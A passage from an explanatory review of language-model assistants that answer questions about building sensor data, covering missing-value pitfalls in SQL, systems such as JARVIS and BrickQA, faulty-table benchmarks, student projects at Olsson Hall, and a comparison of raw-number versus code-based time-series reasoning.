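| 12:00 | 26.5 |
| 13:00 | 27.0 |
| 14:00 | 25.0 |

Someone asks when the room was hottest. Here are two queries, with their results in PostgreSQL, a widely used database:

```
SELECT time FROM readings
ORDER BY roomtemp DESC LIMIT 1;      -- 11:00

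SELECT time FROM readings
WHERE roomtemp IS NOT NULL
ORDER BY roomtemp DESC LIMIT 1;      -- 13:00
```

Both queries sort the readings from high to low and take the first row. PostgreSQL sorts NULL as if it were larger than any number, so the first query returns the hour when the sensor was off. The output is an ordinary time of day, and the assistant would report that the room was hottest at 11:00.

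Omitting the same condition doesn't affect the mean, which is 24.8 °C either way because SQL's average function skips NULL. It can affect the share of readings above 26 °C. The correct share is two out of five, or 40%, but a query that divides by the number of rows gives two out of six, or 33%. In Python's pandas library, `(temp > 26).mean()` also gives 33%, because a comparison with a missing value counts as false. Testing an assistant only on averages would not reveal this error.

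Excluding empty entries can still produce a misleading answer. If the sensor had failed at 13:00 instead, the corrected query would return 12:00 without indicating that the hottest reading might be missing. The condition also fails to exclude placeholder values such as -999. Reporting the number of missing readings would at least warn the user about gaps.

### Taking the filter out of the model's hands

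JARVIS divides the work between two language models and ordinary software. For a question such as "When was our room coldest today?" it goes through these steps:

1. A planning model reads the question along with a short list of facts, such as which database entry "our room" refers to and today's date. It writes out what the question means and fills in whatever the user left unsaid.
2. The same model drafts the form of the reply. Here it adds the temperature, since someone who asks when the room was coldest probably also wants to know how cold it got. It then works backwards from the draft to the data and calculations needed, and writes them as structured instructions.
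3. Fixed rules turn the instructions into SQL. They translate the names and always add the condition that excludes missing values.
4. Python carries out the statistics, using short expressions from the instructions.
5. A second model turns the results into a reply, following the draft. If a step failed or there were no readings, its prompt tells it to explain that.

Lee and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the planning model and trained it further on 53 worked examples by HVAC experts. LG's EXAONE 3.5, of about the same size, wrote the replies. Both are small enough to run on a server in the building.

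The rules in step 3 generate the conditions for fetching data, so the model can't leave one out. But a model still writes the expressions in step 4, and these can calculate the wrong thing without raising an error. This happened when Lee and colleagues switched off the drafting of the reply and asked for the week's average temperature in "my room and the room next door". The system averaged both rooms together. If one room had been at 20 °C and the other at 26 °C, it would have reported 23 °C, which is neither room's average. With drafting switched on, the draft had places for two numbers and the system calculated both.

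### How well JARVIS did

The 80 questions for training and testing came from four invented users, two residents and two building managers. Lee and colleagues trained the planning model on questions from one resident and one manager and tested it on the 27 questions from the other two. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 2.5 each scored every reply twice on a scale of 1 to 5. JARVIS averaged more than 4.0 for both relevance and truthfulness (agreement with the experts' answer), and 3.7 for helpfulness.

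It beat TAG, a general-purpose system in which one model writes the SQL and another writes the reply. TAG wrote faulty SQL for 4 of the 27 questions. For another 3, it fetched the right data but more than the second model could read.

The scores can't be converted into a share of correct answers. An average truthfulness of 4.1 could come from 27 mostly accurate replies, or from 21 perfect replies and 6 completely false ones. With so few questions, each reply counts for nearly 4% of the test.

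In a separate study, 22 people rated ten replies from different versions of the system. The model judges' scores were close to the median human rating and ranked the versions in nearly the same order. This supports using model judges here, though ten replies is a small sample. Some of the participant figures also look wrong. The paper reports that 8.6% worked in HVAC-related industries, which is not a whole number of people out of 22.

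Removing either the query rules or the Python step made the replies worse. The version without the Python step fetched data about as accurately as the version without the query rules, but its replies scored lower, so fetching the right readings is not enough to produce good replies. Lee and colleagues did not test the missing-value filter by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

In 1 of the 27 cases, JARVIS's planning model left out or added a bracket, which made its instructions unreadable. Pattern-matching rules now fix such errors. When asked to compare two equal temperatures, JARVIS replied that one was "larger by 0". The reply model follows the draft closely, which makes omissions and hallucinated figures less likely but the language stiff.

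Some of the questions were about data that don't exist, such as readings from a room without sensors or a period outside the record. JARVIS should reply that it has no data. Lee and colleagues give no separate score for these questions, so it is unclear how often it did. The design handles the easy case, in which the query returns nothing. But if the planning model matches an unmonitored corridor to the office beside it, the query returns the office's readings and nothing triggers the no-data reply.

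Assistants that simply write code have the same weakness. *Flash-Fusion* (2025), a study of questions about sensor streams, used one as a baseline. It describes this assistant as the strongest of its four baselines but unable to detect questions outside the data. The study's only change was to add an instruction to decline such questions.

Questions that the available data can't answer may be common in practice. Jung calculated what share of a fixed set of operational questions could be supported by the recorded data from each of 37 real buildings. The median was 16%, so even a perfect assistant would have to turn down most of the questions in a typical building.

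### Finding the right sensor

JARVIS gets a ready-made list of rooms and column names for each user. Such a list is harder to maintain for a building with thousands of sensors and labels such as AHU_1_SAT (the supply air temperature of the first air-handling unit). Many newer systems instead rely on a machine-readable description of the building, made up of short, linked statements, such as that an airflow box feeds a particular room or that a sensor belongs to that box. Brick is a common vocabulary for these statements.

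Mulayim, Prakash and colleagues (2025) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built an assistant around such descriptions in *Extraction and Analysis of Time Series Data from Building Automation Systems*. GPT-4o writes a query in SPARQL, the query language for these networks, to find the reference of the right series. The system then fetches that series from the building's control system and does the calculation or draws the chart. JARVIS is given the link between "our room" and its readings as part of the input, whereas the model in the Berkeley Lab system has to find that link for each question. This lets the system work in any building that has a description, but it adds a step that can go wrong.

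A mistake in that step is easy to miss. Suppose the question is whether Room 214 was too warm on Tuesday and the description lists three series for the room, again with invented values:

| Series | Mean, 09:00 to 17:00 |
|---|---|
| Air temperature in the room | 25.8 °C |
| Target temperature | 22.0 °C |
| Temperature of the air supplied to the room | 17.9 °C |

All three temperature series are in degrees Celsius, cover the same hours and have no gaps. If the query selects the target temperature, the code runs and the assistant reports an average of 22.0 °C, which looks ideal. Later steps can't reveal the error because they correctly process the wrong series, and recomputing its mean gives 22.0 again. To catch the mistake, someone has to check which series the assistant used, which they can do only if the answer or the trace names it.

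*BuildingQA* (2025) tested this first step with 188 questions on four buildings. The best system reached an F1 score of 0.38. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of returned items that are right, with recall $R$, the share of right items that were returned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A query that returns all ten correct sensors plus ten wrong ones scores 0.67. If the assistant then averages all twenty, half of the series in the average come from the wrong sensors.

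*BrickQA* (Ko, Jung and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with an agent that explores the description over up to 15 rounds, in which it can search for names, look up connections and try out queries. (This is Hyeyun Eunice Jung of Stanford, who did not write the building survey.) Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the four buildings, the agent reached an average F1 of 0.69 when its prompt included 5,000 statements from the description, compared with 0.51 for a simpler agent. In the largest building, which has 1,292 sensors and other data points, it reached only about 0.41.

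Exploring helped most when the wording was vague. The benchmark includes rewordings at five levels, from nearly literal to very loose. Between the third and fifth levels, the simpler agent's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.23, while the exploring agent's fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. In the first JARVIS experiment, by contrast, a list of matching terms was not enough.

F1 scores overstate the number of harmful errors. One question asked for the data points in a building, and the agent returned 1,257 of them but scored zero because the reference answer also had a column with each point's type. An error on another question would have mattered to a user. The agent was asked which components provide the target temperatures for the rooms, and it listed real equipment, but chose central air-handling units instead of the boxes that serve single rooms. None of its 232 rows matched the 222 correct ones.

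Ko and colleagues also gave the agent ten questions that needed calculations on readings from one fan coil unit, and it got nine right. The tenth asked for the heating valve's position "when the fan status was off". The data had no on/off signal, only the fan's speed, and the agent kept looking for the signal instead of treating a speed of zero as off. If an assistant reported such a failed search as "the fan was never off yesterday", it would be making a false statement about the building.

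Often, though, a bad query returns nothing, so the user can see that it failed. In *Query Relaxation for LLM-Generated SPARQL Queries over Building Knowledge Graphs*, Paul, Prakash and Pritoni (2026) collected 1,823 of these failures from the same benchmark. In 78.5% of them, the model had used terms that appear in neither the building's description nor its vocabulary. Their method drops or loosens a query's conditions until it returns something, which worked for 44% of the failed queries. On average, these queries recovered about half of the desired values, but about half of the rows they returned were incorrect.

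Paul and colleagues suggest giving these results to a person or back to the agent as a clue for correcting the query. This limit is sensible because an assistant that calculated directly from the results would replace an obvious failure with a silent error.

### Do models notice bad readings?

Even the right series can contain bad readings. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google Research, tests how language models handle faulty tables. The tables cover subjects such as health and education, not building sensors, but many of the faults also occur in sensor data, including empty entries, placeholder values such as -1 or 9999, impossible extremes, and values that contradict each other. Experts wrote programs to insert the faults into at most 10% of the rows, in places where an ordinary calculation would give a wrong answer or crash. The correct answer was calculated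 from a repaired version of the table.

In an example from the paper, three taxi rides cost $18.50, $25.00 and $28.75. The first ride was 5.3 miles and the third was 7.0 miles, but the second ride's distance is missing. A program that divides total fares by total miles, skipping the empty entry, gets $5.87 per mile because it includes the second ride's fare but not its distance. Leaving out the whole ride gives $3.84, close to the $3.52 for the complete data. The same error occurs when calculating energy use per occupied hour if the energy meter kept working while the occupancy sensor was offline.

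The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models could run Python.

| Model | Clean table | Missing values | Placeholder or error values | Extreme values | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 40 | 47 | 65 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 14 |

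GPT-4.1 got almost everything right on clean tables but only 38% right when values were missing. Gu and colleagues found that models with access to Python often applied a general routine, such as dropping every row with an empty entry, without identifying what was wrong with the table.

The instructions told the models to watch for all five kinds of fault in the benchmark, including inconsistent formats. An assistant without that warning would probably do no better. The benchmark accepts only one repair per fault, and some repairs require working out the missing value from other columns. With Python, o4-mini got 68% right when the repair was to drop rows and 45% when it had to derive a value. The 68% figure is more relevant to sensor data, because a missing temperature usually can't be derived from another column.

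*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test GPT-5 Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen Plus, which are newer but not among the strongest models of late 2026. The models had trouble both finding the faults and deciding what to do about them.

To study the first problem, they moved only the faulty rows. When GPT-5 Mini read the table directly, it found every relevant faulty row in 44% of cases if those rows were near the top and 61% if they were near the bottom. All three models also missed more faulty rows when they were scattered than when they were close together. Using Python reduced the effect of position but did not eliminate it. Sensor faults can be scattered too, for example when a weak radio link loses a reading every few hours.

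For the second problem, people reviewed 154 of the tables and marked every fault that affected the answer. The models got the original table, the marked table with instructions to correct or exclude the marked values, or a table people had repaired. Marking the faults made little difference. With Python, the models' accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones.

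This supports repairing the data before the model starts calculating, as JARVIS does for missing values. But the people in this experiment chose a repair to suit each question, while JARVIS applies one rule to all of them. That rule is right for calculating an average when a few minutes of readings are missing, but it would remove the rows needed to work out how long the sensor was offline.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model does the work itself. They showed the model several copies of the table with the rows in different orders, merged the faults it reported, and then guided it through checking and handling each one. Accuracy rose by 4 to 19 points across five models, but the method requires extra model calls. Shuffling works when each row can be judged by itself or by comparison with the others in any order. It is less suited to detecting a stuck sensor, which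 repeats the same value for hours, because that pattern is hard to see once the readings are out of order.

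## A university building: power figures and daily summaries

Researchers checked the systems in the last two sections against correct answers written in advance, but many assistants are checked much less thoroughly. Two examples come from Olsson Hall at the University of Virginia, which houses the Living Link Lab, a working office floor that researchers have fitted with sensors. Both are small course projects by student groups, among the eight in Living Link Lab's *2025 Smart & Healthy Buildings Workshop* (2025), held on 12 December 2025. One answers questions about electricity use and the other writes daily reports.

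### Three tools for room power

Xu, Li and colleagues, in *Use LLM to Analyze Sensor Data Stream*, built an assistant that answers questions about the power use of single rooms. The model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, does no calculations itself. It chooses among three functions that the students wrote:

- a list of the rooms that have power data
- the average, highest and lowest power and the total energy for a given room and period
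- the course of the power over a period, as a reduced set of points with basic statistics

In a published example, a user asked how much power room 211 used from 13:45 to 14:15 on 10 November 2025. The assistant gave an average of 84.58 watts (W), a maximum of 170.36 W and an estimated total of 0.042 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Multiplying the average by half an hour gives 42.29 watt-hours (Wh), which matches the estimated total.

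Xu and colleagues report 100% accuracy on numerical questions, but they do not state how many questions they asked. The number matters because a perfect score on a short test is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If a system gets all $n$ questions right, the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 26% for 10 questions and 3% for 100. Even these limits apply only if the questions are a random sample of what users would ask.

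Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model selected the right measurement, called the right tool with valid settings and interpreted the returned numbers accurately. They also credit the model with writing valid database queries, although fixed functions handle the database in their design. These checks compare the answer with the tool's output, so if a tool returned a wrong average and the model repeated it, the answer would pass. The paper describes no separate calculation from the raw readings.

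The result therefore supports only the claim that, on an unknown number of questions, the model picked the right function and correctly reported the numbers it returned. This is useful because choosing the wrong inputs is the main risk with fixed tools. But the published question names the room and gives the period to the minute, which leaves the model little to get wrong.

### Adding up a day in room 211

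The other published answer covers the whole of 10 November. The assistant gave an average of 24.05 W, a total of 0.577 kWh and a table of power by time of day. The average and the total agree, because 24.05 W over 24 hours is 577.2 Wh, but this is weak evidence that either is correct. If the tool calculates energy by multiplying the average by the time, a wrong average would produce a wrong total that still agrees with it.

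The table of power by time of day offers another route to the same figure. Each row covers one or more hours and gives a range for the average power. Suppose the ends of each range are the lowest and highest hourly averages in that row. A row of two hours then gives both values. In a longer row, one hour has the lowest value, one has the highest, and the others lie somewhere between. Since an average of 1 W over an hour is 1 Wh, the hourly averages can be added up directly:

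| Hours starting at | Number of hours | Hourly average (W) | Lowest possible sum (Wh) | Highest possible sum (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 to 09:00 | 10 | 2.3–2.5 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| 10:00 and 11:00 | 2 | 34–98 | 132.0 | 132.0 |
| 12:00 and 13:00 | 2 | about 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 14:00 and 15:00 | 2 | 26–84 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 16:00 and 17:00 | 2 | 2.3–3.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 18:00 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
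| 19:00 to 21:00 | 3 | 54–96 | 204.0 | 246.0 |
| 22:00 and 23:00 | 2 | about 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| **Whole day** | **24** | | **491.1** | **534.7** |

Dividing by 24 gives a daily average between 20.5 and 22.3 W. The stated 24.05 W is 8% to 18% higher. Rounding in the table could explain only about 0.2 W of the difference.

One possible cause is uneven sampling. If the tool took a plain average, about a fifth more readings per hour in the busy periods would explain the difference. There are some signs of irregular sampling. The answer for 13:45 to 14:15 used 14 data points. *Spatial Energy Visualization and Nighttime Anomaly Detection*, a project from the same course by Bretton, Chase and colleagues, describes the lab's power sensors as recording once a minute, which would give 30.

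The lab has lost readings before. Wang, Change and colleagues (2022), in *The Hitchiker's Guide to Successful Living Lab Operations*, describe sensors that kept transmitting while walls blocked more and more of their data. They also had "smart" outlets that switched off when they detected nobody, which stopped the data late at night. A loss of that kind would leave fewer readings from idle hours and raise a plain average.

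The mismatch in the figures for room 211 is a good reason to go back to the raw readings, but it doesn't prove an error. The ranges may mean something else, or the model may have miscopied a value when it condensed the day into eight rows. Link Lab, which runs the database, lists energy in kWh as a standard measurement alongside power in watts. If the meter in room 211 records both, its energy readings could show which average is right.

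The table is consistent with the half-hour answer if some equipment came on almost exactly at 14:00. It gives an average of about 2.3 W for the hour from 13:00, so nearly all the energy used between 13:45 and 14:15 must have been used after 14:00. That requires about 167 W from 14:00 to 14:15, just below the stated maximum of 170.36 W. The room would then have drawn about 2 W in the first half of the period and 167 W in the second, so the reported average of 84.58 W is far from the power drawn in either half.

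### From watts to people

The user had asked what activities took place in room 211 that day. The assistant labelled 10:00 to 11:00 as "class/occupancy" and 19:00 to 21:00 as "evening study/lab", and described the low-power periods as unoccupied. It had only the power readings, with no motion or CO2 data and no timetable.

Xu and colleagues write that the model's answer agrees completely with a manual analysis, which they illustrate with a chart of the room's power. This suggests that the model correctly divided the day where the load changed. The agreement doesn't show whether anyone was in the room, because there was no record of people to compare with. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a lecture from studying, cleaning or equipment testing from power alone. They are more confident that power shows when a room is active, but equipment can run in an empty room, and people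 can be in a room without using any equipment.

According to Bretton and colleagues, the lab's power sensors cover the outlets and lighting. Someone reading by daylight with a laptop on battery adds nothing to the total, while a projector left on after a class makes the class look longer. Bretton and colleagues built their system to find this kind of waste by flagging unusual power use at night. A late spike could therefore count as evening study in one project and as a forgotten device in the other. When Bretton and colleagues added 50 artificial spikes to the data, each of their methods caught at least 48. This tests whether the methods find spikes, but only someone on site could tell whether a real spike was waste.

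Hourly averages also don't show how much power a device drew or how long it ran. The assistant labelled the hour from 18:00, which averaged 7.0 W, as "brief use?". The idle load was 2.3 W, and the other 4.7 W could come from a 100-watt device running for about three minutes or a 5-watt charger running for most of the hour.

Xu and colleagues suggest adding other signals, such as CO2 and motion. In *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026) used CO2, its rate of change, temperature, humidity and the season to train three kinds of statistical model to tell whether a student apartment in Stockholm was occupied. All three were right about 83% of the time, which means they were wrong for about four hours a day.

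This case was easy in some ways, because the apartment was small enough for one person's breath to change the CO2 level clearly, and the models learned from data that recorded when the apartment was occupied. But most stays lasted less than an hour, which gives CO2 little time to build up. The assistant in Olsson Hall had a single signal and no examples to learn from.

Identifying the activity is harder than detecting people. For another project at the Living Link Lab workshop, students compared 10,255 meetings held in the lab between 2018 and 2025. The rise in CO2 differed only slightly between types of meeting, with a lot of overlap. Volatile organic compounds (VOCs), gases from sources such as cleaning products, furniture and people, distinguished the types somewhat better. So even with a CO2 sensor, an assistant would have little basis for calling one busy hour a class and another a study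 session.

Some published scores for detecting occupancy are higher. Neubauer and colleagues list a study in which Google's Gemini detected whether offices were occupied with 95.8% accuracy. Such a score means little unless we know how often the rooms were empty. The meeting room in the CO2 example at the start was empty for 148 of 168 hours, so an assistant that always answered "empty" would be right 88% of the time and never detect a meeting.

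A stronger model may still fail to notice that its data are not enough to answer a question. Jung asked his agent, which uses a newer model, to name the cause of a temperature change when the data fitted two causes equally well. It should have declined, but it named a cause in 48 of 80 attempts. When the series needed for an ordinary question was missing, it answered in only 8 of 331 attempts. A missing series is easy to notice because a search for it finds nothing. A question about people in room 211 is more like the temperature question, because there are plenty of readings with clear steps in them, and nothing in the output shows that they are not enough to answer it.

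Wang and colleagues recommend measuring people directly, for example by counting them, instead of relying on a stand-in such as CO2. The lab's database has standard entries for motion sensors and door contacts, which an assistant could use to check its guess in rooms that have them. In other rooms, the data support the answer "the power use rose at 19:00" but not "people came in to study at 19:00".

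### Daily summaries and a score out of 50

The daily reports raise a different problem, because a page of prose has no single right answer to compare it with. Kumar, Dixit and colleagues, in *AI Generated Building Summary*, had the free version of ChatGPT summarise a week of data from the second floor of Olsson Hall in November 2025. The data covered CO2, VOCs and the number of people. They tried three ways of prompting:

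- **Plain prompt:** a general request for a summary, together with the data. The seven daily summaries averaged 38 out of 50.
- **Background on the building:** the same request with information about the building and the data, such as usual limits for CO2 and VOCs and how the number of people typically affects them. The average rose to about 43.
- **Preprocessed data:** the plain request with a tidier table that included hourly averages. Kumar and colleagues describe the scores as very similar to those for the plain prompt.

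The scores come from a rubric with five criteria, each worth up to 10 points: accuracy of the data, completeness, interpretation of trends, clarity, and useful, balanced recommendations. Kumar and colleagues do not state who did the scoring or whether anyone checked every number against the data. They attribute the higher score with background information to better coverage, interpretation and recommendations. Giving a model the usual CO2 limits helps it write more about CO2 but doesn't make its figures more accurate.

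Accuracy is worth only a fifth of the total. A summary with 3 points for accuracy, which the scoring guide defines as poor with frequent errors, and 10 for everything else gets

$$3 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 43$$

That equals the best method's average. If accuracy received the minimum of 1 point, the total would still be 41, above the plain prompt's average.

An invented figure can improve the other marks. Suppose a summary reports a CO2 peak on Tuesday afternoon that no sensor recorded, and recommends more ventilation at that time. The invented peak gives the summary a clear trend and a practical recommendation, but a building manager who follows it will change the ventilation for no reason. Kumar and colleagues write that the plain-prompt summaries consistently used accurate data, so those summaries may not contain such errors, but readers can't tell from the total. Reporting accuracy separately,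 and rejecting any summary with a wrong figure however well it reads, would solve this.

The accuracy criterion also measures only whether the summary matches the sensor readings. Another group at the workshop found significant drift in about a third of the sensors it examined. A summary that correctly repeats a drifted reading deserves full marks under the rubric but misinforms the reader.

The input may have been a problem too. The database query that Kumar and colleagues describe returns the minimum, maximum and standard deviation (a measure of spread) for each hour, but no average. If the plain prompt contained only these figures, ChatGPT could not have worked out the true hourly averages. Take two invented hours:

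| | Minutes at 450 ppm | Minutes at 1,400 ppm | Minimum | Maximum | Standard deviation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour A | 55 | 5 | 450 | 1,400 | 263 | 529 |
| Hour B | 5 | 55 | 450 | 1,400 | 263 | 1,321 |

The air was fresh for nearly all of hour A and stuffy for nearly all of hour B, but the three figures in the query are identical. Kumar and colleagues suggest that preprocessing made little difference because ChatGPT probably calculated the same statistics from the raw data. With this input, ChatGPT would have had to guess any average it gave, and scoring answers for clear, complete prose might not reveal the guess.

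### Checking the facts one by one

*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) studied sensor-based summaries that older adults share with their families. A researcher compared every fact in four days of summaries with the raw data and found none that was objectively wrong, though four days is a small sample. The paper also cites factual accuracy of 91.49% and 87.93% for the two earlier systems on which it modelled its own.

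Even at those rates, errors can be common in whole summaries, because each summary contains many facts. If each fact has a 91.49% chance of being right, independently of the others, a summary with ten facts is free of errors only about 41% of the time ($0.9149^{10} \approx 0.41$). A reader who relies on the whole page needs to know how often summaries have no errors, which a score out of 50 can't show.

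Using a language model as the judge saves work but can make the check circular. In *Data-driven and distributed governance of building facilities management using decentralized autonomous organization* (2026), ChatGPT wrote reference summaries for made-up building data, and Claude compared an assistant's summaries with them. The assistant scored 92% for correctness over 100 cases. An author checked that the reference summaries made sense, but a plausible wrong average would pass this check. Claude would then count the same mistake by the assistant as correct, and the assistant could lose marks for giving the right number.

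### Giving the model less to get wrong

A designer can limit what the model has to work out instead of checking the finished text. JARVIS does much the same by building its queries from fixed rules. In *X-BCD*, Civitarese and Bettini (2026) limit the model's work in a system that describes changes in the daily habits of people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition that can precede dementia. They tested it on 12 to 30 months of data from the homes of 17 patients.

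Ordinary software does most of the analysis:

1. It turns each day's readings into figures with a plain meaning, such as hours of deep sleep or number of steps.
2. It looks for dates when these figures shifted in a lasting way, with at least three months between one change and the next.
3. Within each period, it groups similar days into routines, such as a weekday and a weekend sleep pattern.
4. It compares the routines before and after each change and labels them, for example as stable, drifting, new or gone.

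The method uses a language model only after these steps. The model is a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma, which has extra training on medical data. It first describes each routine in words from the routine's average values, and it never receives the raw readings. A fixed template combines these descriptions with the labels from step 4, and the model then explains the change to a clinician.

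Neurologists compared a random selection of the explanations with charts of the sensor data and found them all consistent. Civitarese and Bettini, who do not give the number of cases, still call the remaining risk of hallucination a significant challenge for clinical use. They suggest adding fixed software checks that compare the text with the raw sensor values.

An example in their own paper shows why this would help. The model describes a patient who typically sleeps for about 8 hours and spends 8.75 hours in bed. It then divides the sleep into 3.66 hours of light sleep, 1.77 hours of REM sleep and 4.34 hours of deep sleep, which add up to 9.77 hours, more than the patient spent in bed.

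The error is probably in the figure for deep sleep, 4.34 hours. Subtracting the 3.66 hours of light sleep from 8 hours leaves exactly that amount, so the figure may cover all sleep that was not light, including REM sleep. Deep sleep would then be about 2.57 hours, or 32% of the night, whereas the text implies 54%. The published example doesn't show whether the mistake came from the model or from the software before it. If it came from the software, the model repeated its input correctly, and limiting the model further would not have helped. Checking that the stages add up to the total would have caught the mistake in either case.

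A description that matches the data can still mislead if readers assume the wrong reason for a change. Civitarese and Bettini point out that a patient who wears the smartwatch less often may appear less active. They propose including how long the patient wore the watch in the explanation, so that a clinician can tell whether the patient took fewer steps or the watch recorded fewer hours.

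## A controlled test: raw numbers, code, or both

X-BCD does not give its language model the raw readings. Other assistants paste them into the prompt or let the model query them with code. Comparing these designs across studies is hard because each study has its own data, questions and models. In June 2026, Filip Rechtorík, Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner of Charles University in Prague gave the same questions to the same models in three ways. Their paper, *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, also sorts the errors in about 10,450 answers by type.

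### Three ways to see the same series

The three setups differed in what the model received:

- **Raw numbers:** The prompt contained the series as text. The model could reason at length but had to answer in a single turn.
- **Code only:** The model did not see the readings. It wrote Python programs to query them, received the output or error message, and continued until it was ready to answer.
- **Both:** The model had the numbers in its prompt and could also run code.

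VayuBuddy's design is close to the code-only setup.

All the questions were multiple choice and came from two sets. The first, *TimeSeriesExam* (Cai, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024), has 746 questions, generated from 104 templates, on patterns, noise, similarity, anomalies and causality. The second has 2,000 questions on features such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden breaks, and uses series from *Evaluating Large Language Models on Time Series Feature Understanding* (Fons, Kaur and colleagues, 2024). A typical question is which of two series has the larger cycles.

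Rechtorík and colleagues tested two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, so they could read the full reasoning behind each answer. gpt-oss-120b was VayuChat's default model in September 2025. Qwen often reasoned for so long on the second set that it struggled to give an answer, so only gpt-oss-120b has full results for that set.

### Both together worked best

| Test set and model | Raw numbers | Code only | Both | Random guessing |
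|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| First set, Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| Second set, gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |

The scores look better than they are, because guessing alone gets 40.1% on the first set. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

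where $a$ is its accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing. For gpt-oss-120b on the first set, this gives 42% with raw numbers, 51% with code and 63% with both. For Qwen with code only, it gives 27%.

Qwen scored 7 points lower with code alone, which Rechtorík and colleagues attribute to weak coding skills. Their conclusion that code access "consistently improves accuracy" therefore holds only when the model is also given the raw numbers.

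Code's advantage over raw numbers may come partly from a limit on how long the models could reason. On the first set, gpt-oss-120b hit the limit and had to answer at once in 26.8% of its raw-number answers, compared with 4.2% of its code-only answers, which could explain the gap in scores. On the second set, it hit the limit in only 5.8% of raw-number answers, too few to explain the whole gap. Even if all of these answers were wrong and extra time had corrected them, the raw-number score would have been 61.4%, still below the 63.0% for code.

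The best setup also depended on the question. These are some of gpt-oss-120b's results on the second set:

| Question about | Raw numbers | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 88.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Seasonal cycles | 56.0% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| Anomalies, such as spikes | 74.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Sudden breaks | 52.0% | 44.0% | 49.5% |
| Stationarity (whether properties such as the mean stay the same) | 28.0% | 46.0% | 51.5% |
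| Volatility (how the amount of variation behaves) | 15.0% | 27.5% | 31.0% |

Code helped most when the question called for a statistical test or a calculation over moving windows. It hurt when the question was about spikes or sudden breaks, which a model can sometimes find by reading the numbers. In building data, a sudden break might mean someone replaced or moved a sensor. An agent that gets only the output of its own programs can miss such a break if it never writes code to check for one.

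Giving the model both raw numbers and code is practical only for short series. A year of one-minute readings has 525,600 values, too many to paste into these models' prompts. A chart may substitute for the raw numbers. In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 without code on the first set of questions. It got 72.4% right from the numbers as text, 78.4% from line charts and 80.8% from text and charts together.

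On the causality questions, though, calculation did better than charts. GPT-5 got 41.7% right with text and charts, while the weaker gpt-oss-120b got 75.0% with numbers and code. Zisling and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model that got 89.9% on the whole exam. Its training included new questions from a modified version of the program that generated the exam, and it got only 53.2% on a broader test.

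### Most errors were in the reasoning

To find out why answers failed, Rechtorík and colleagues had a language model read each trace and fill in a questionnaire. The table gives the share of answers with each problem, combining both models and both sets. Nearly four-fifths of the answers came from gpt-oss-120b. An answer could have several problems, and even a correct answer could have some.

| Problem | Raw numbers | Code only | Both |
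|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong core strategy | 33% | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong method within a suitable strategy | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Misunderstood a key concept | 40% | 32% | 31% |
| Unsupported assumption | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Misinterpreted a result | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Too little evidence for the answer | 47% | 30% | 25% |
| Coding mistake that affected the result | – | 4% | 3% |
| Hallucinated values | 0% | 0% | 0% |

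The strategy is the general approach, such as running a statistical test, and the method is the particular test or threshold. On questions about stationarity, the models relied on simple arithmetic in 94% of answers when given raw numbers. With code, they ran a statistical test, a more suitable strategy, in 78% of answers, and gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 28% to 46%.

A suitable strategy can still fail on sensor data. Suppose someone asks whether a building's indoor temperature follows the outdoor temperature, and the agent sensibly decides to measure the correlation between them. If both rise and fall in a smooth daily cycle and the indoor peak comes six hours later, the correlation between readings from the same hour is exactly zero. A program that compares only those readings would find no relationship, although one series is a delayed copy of the other. The judge's explanations mention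 failures to allow for a time shift, as well as thresholds that the agent chose arbitrarily.

A wrong method is counted only when the strategy is suitable, so the first two rows can be added to give the share of answers with either problem. That share is 40% with raw numbers, 34% with code and 28% with both raw numbers and code. Code removed most of the wrong strategies, but wrong methods replaced many of them. Wrong methods are harder for a user to spot because the answer comes with a recognised test and a precise result.

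The 4% for coding mistakes covers only bugs in code that ran without crashing. Misinterpreted results were about eight times as common. A reviewer who checks only whether the code does what the agent intended would miss most of the problems in this table. Among answers with a wrong method, the judge also found a misinterpreted result in 95% and an unsupported assumption in 85%.

Fewer than 1 answer in 200 contained hallucinated values, which rounds to 0%. But the models only had to choose an option, so they had little reason to write new figures. Assistants that write reports do sometimes invent figures. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026) found that explanations from four specialised systems often contained claims that the series did not support.

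### Half of a square wave

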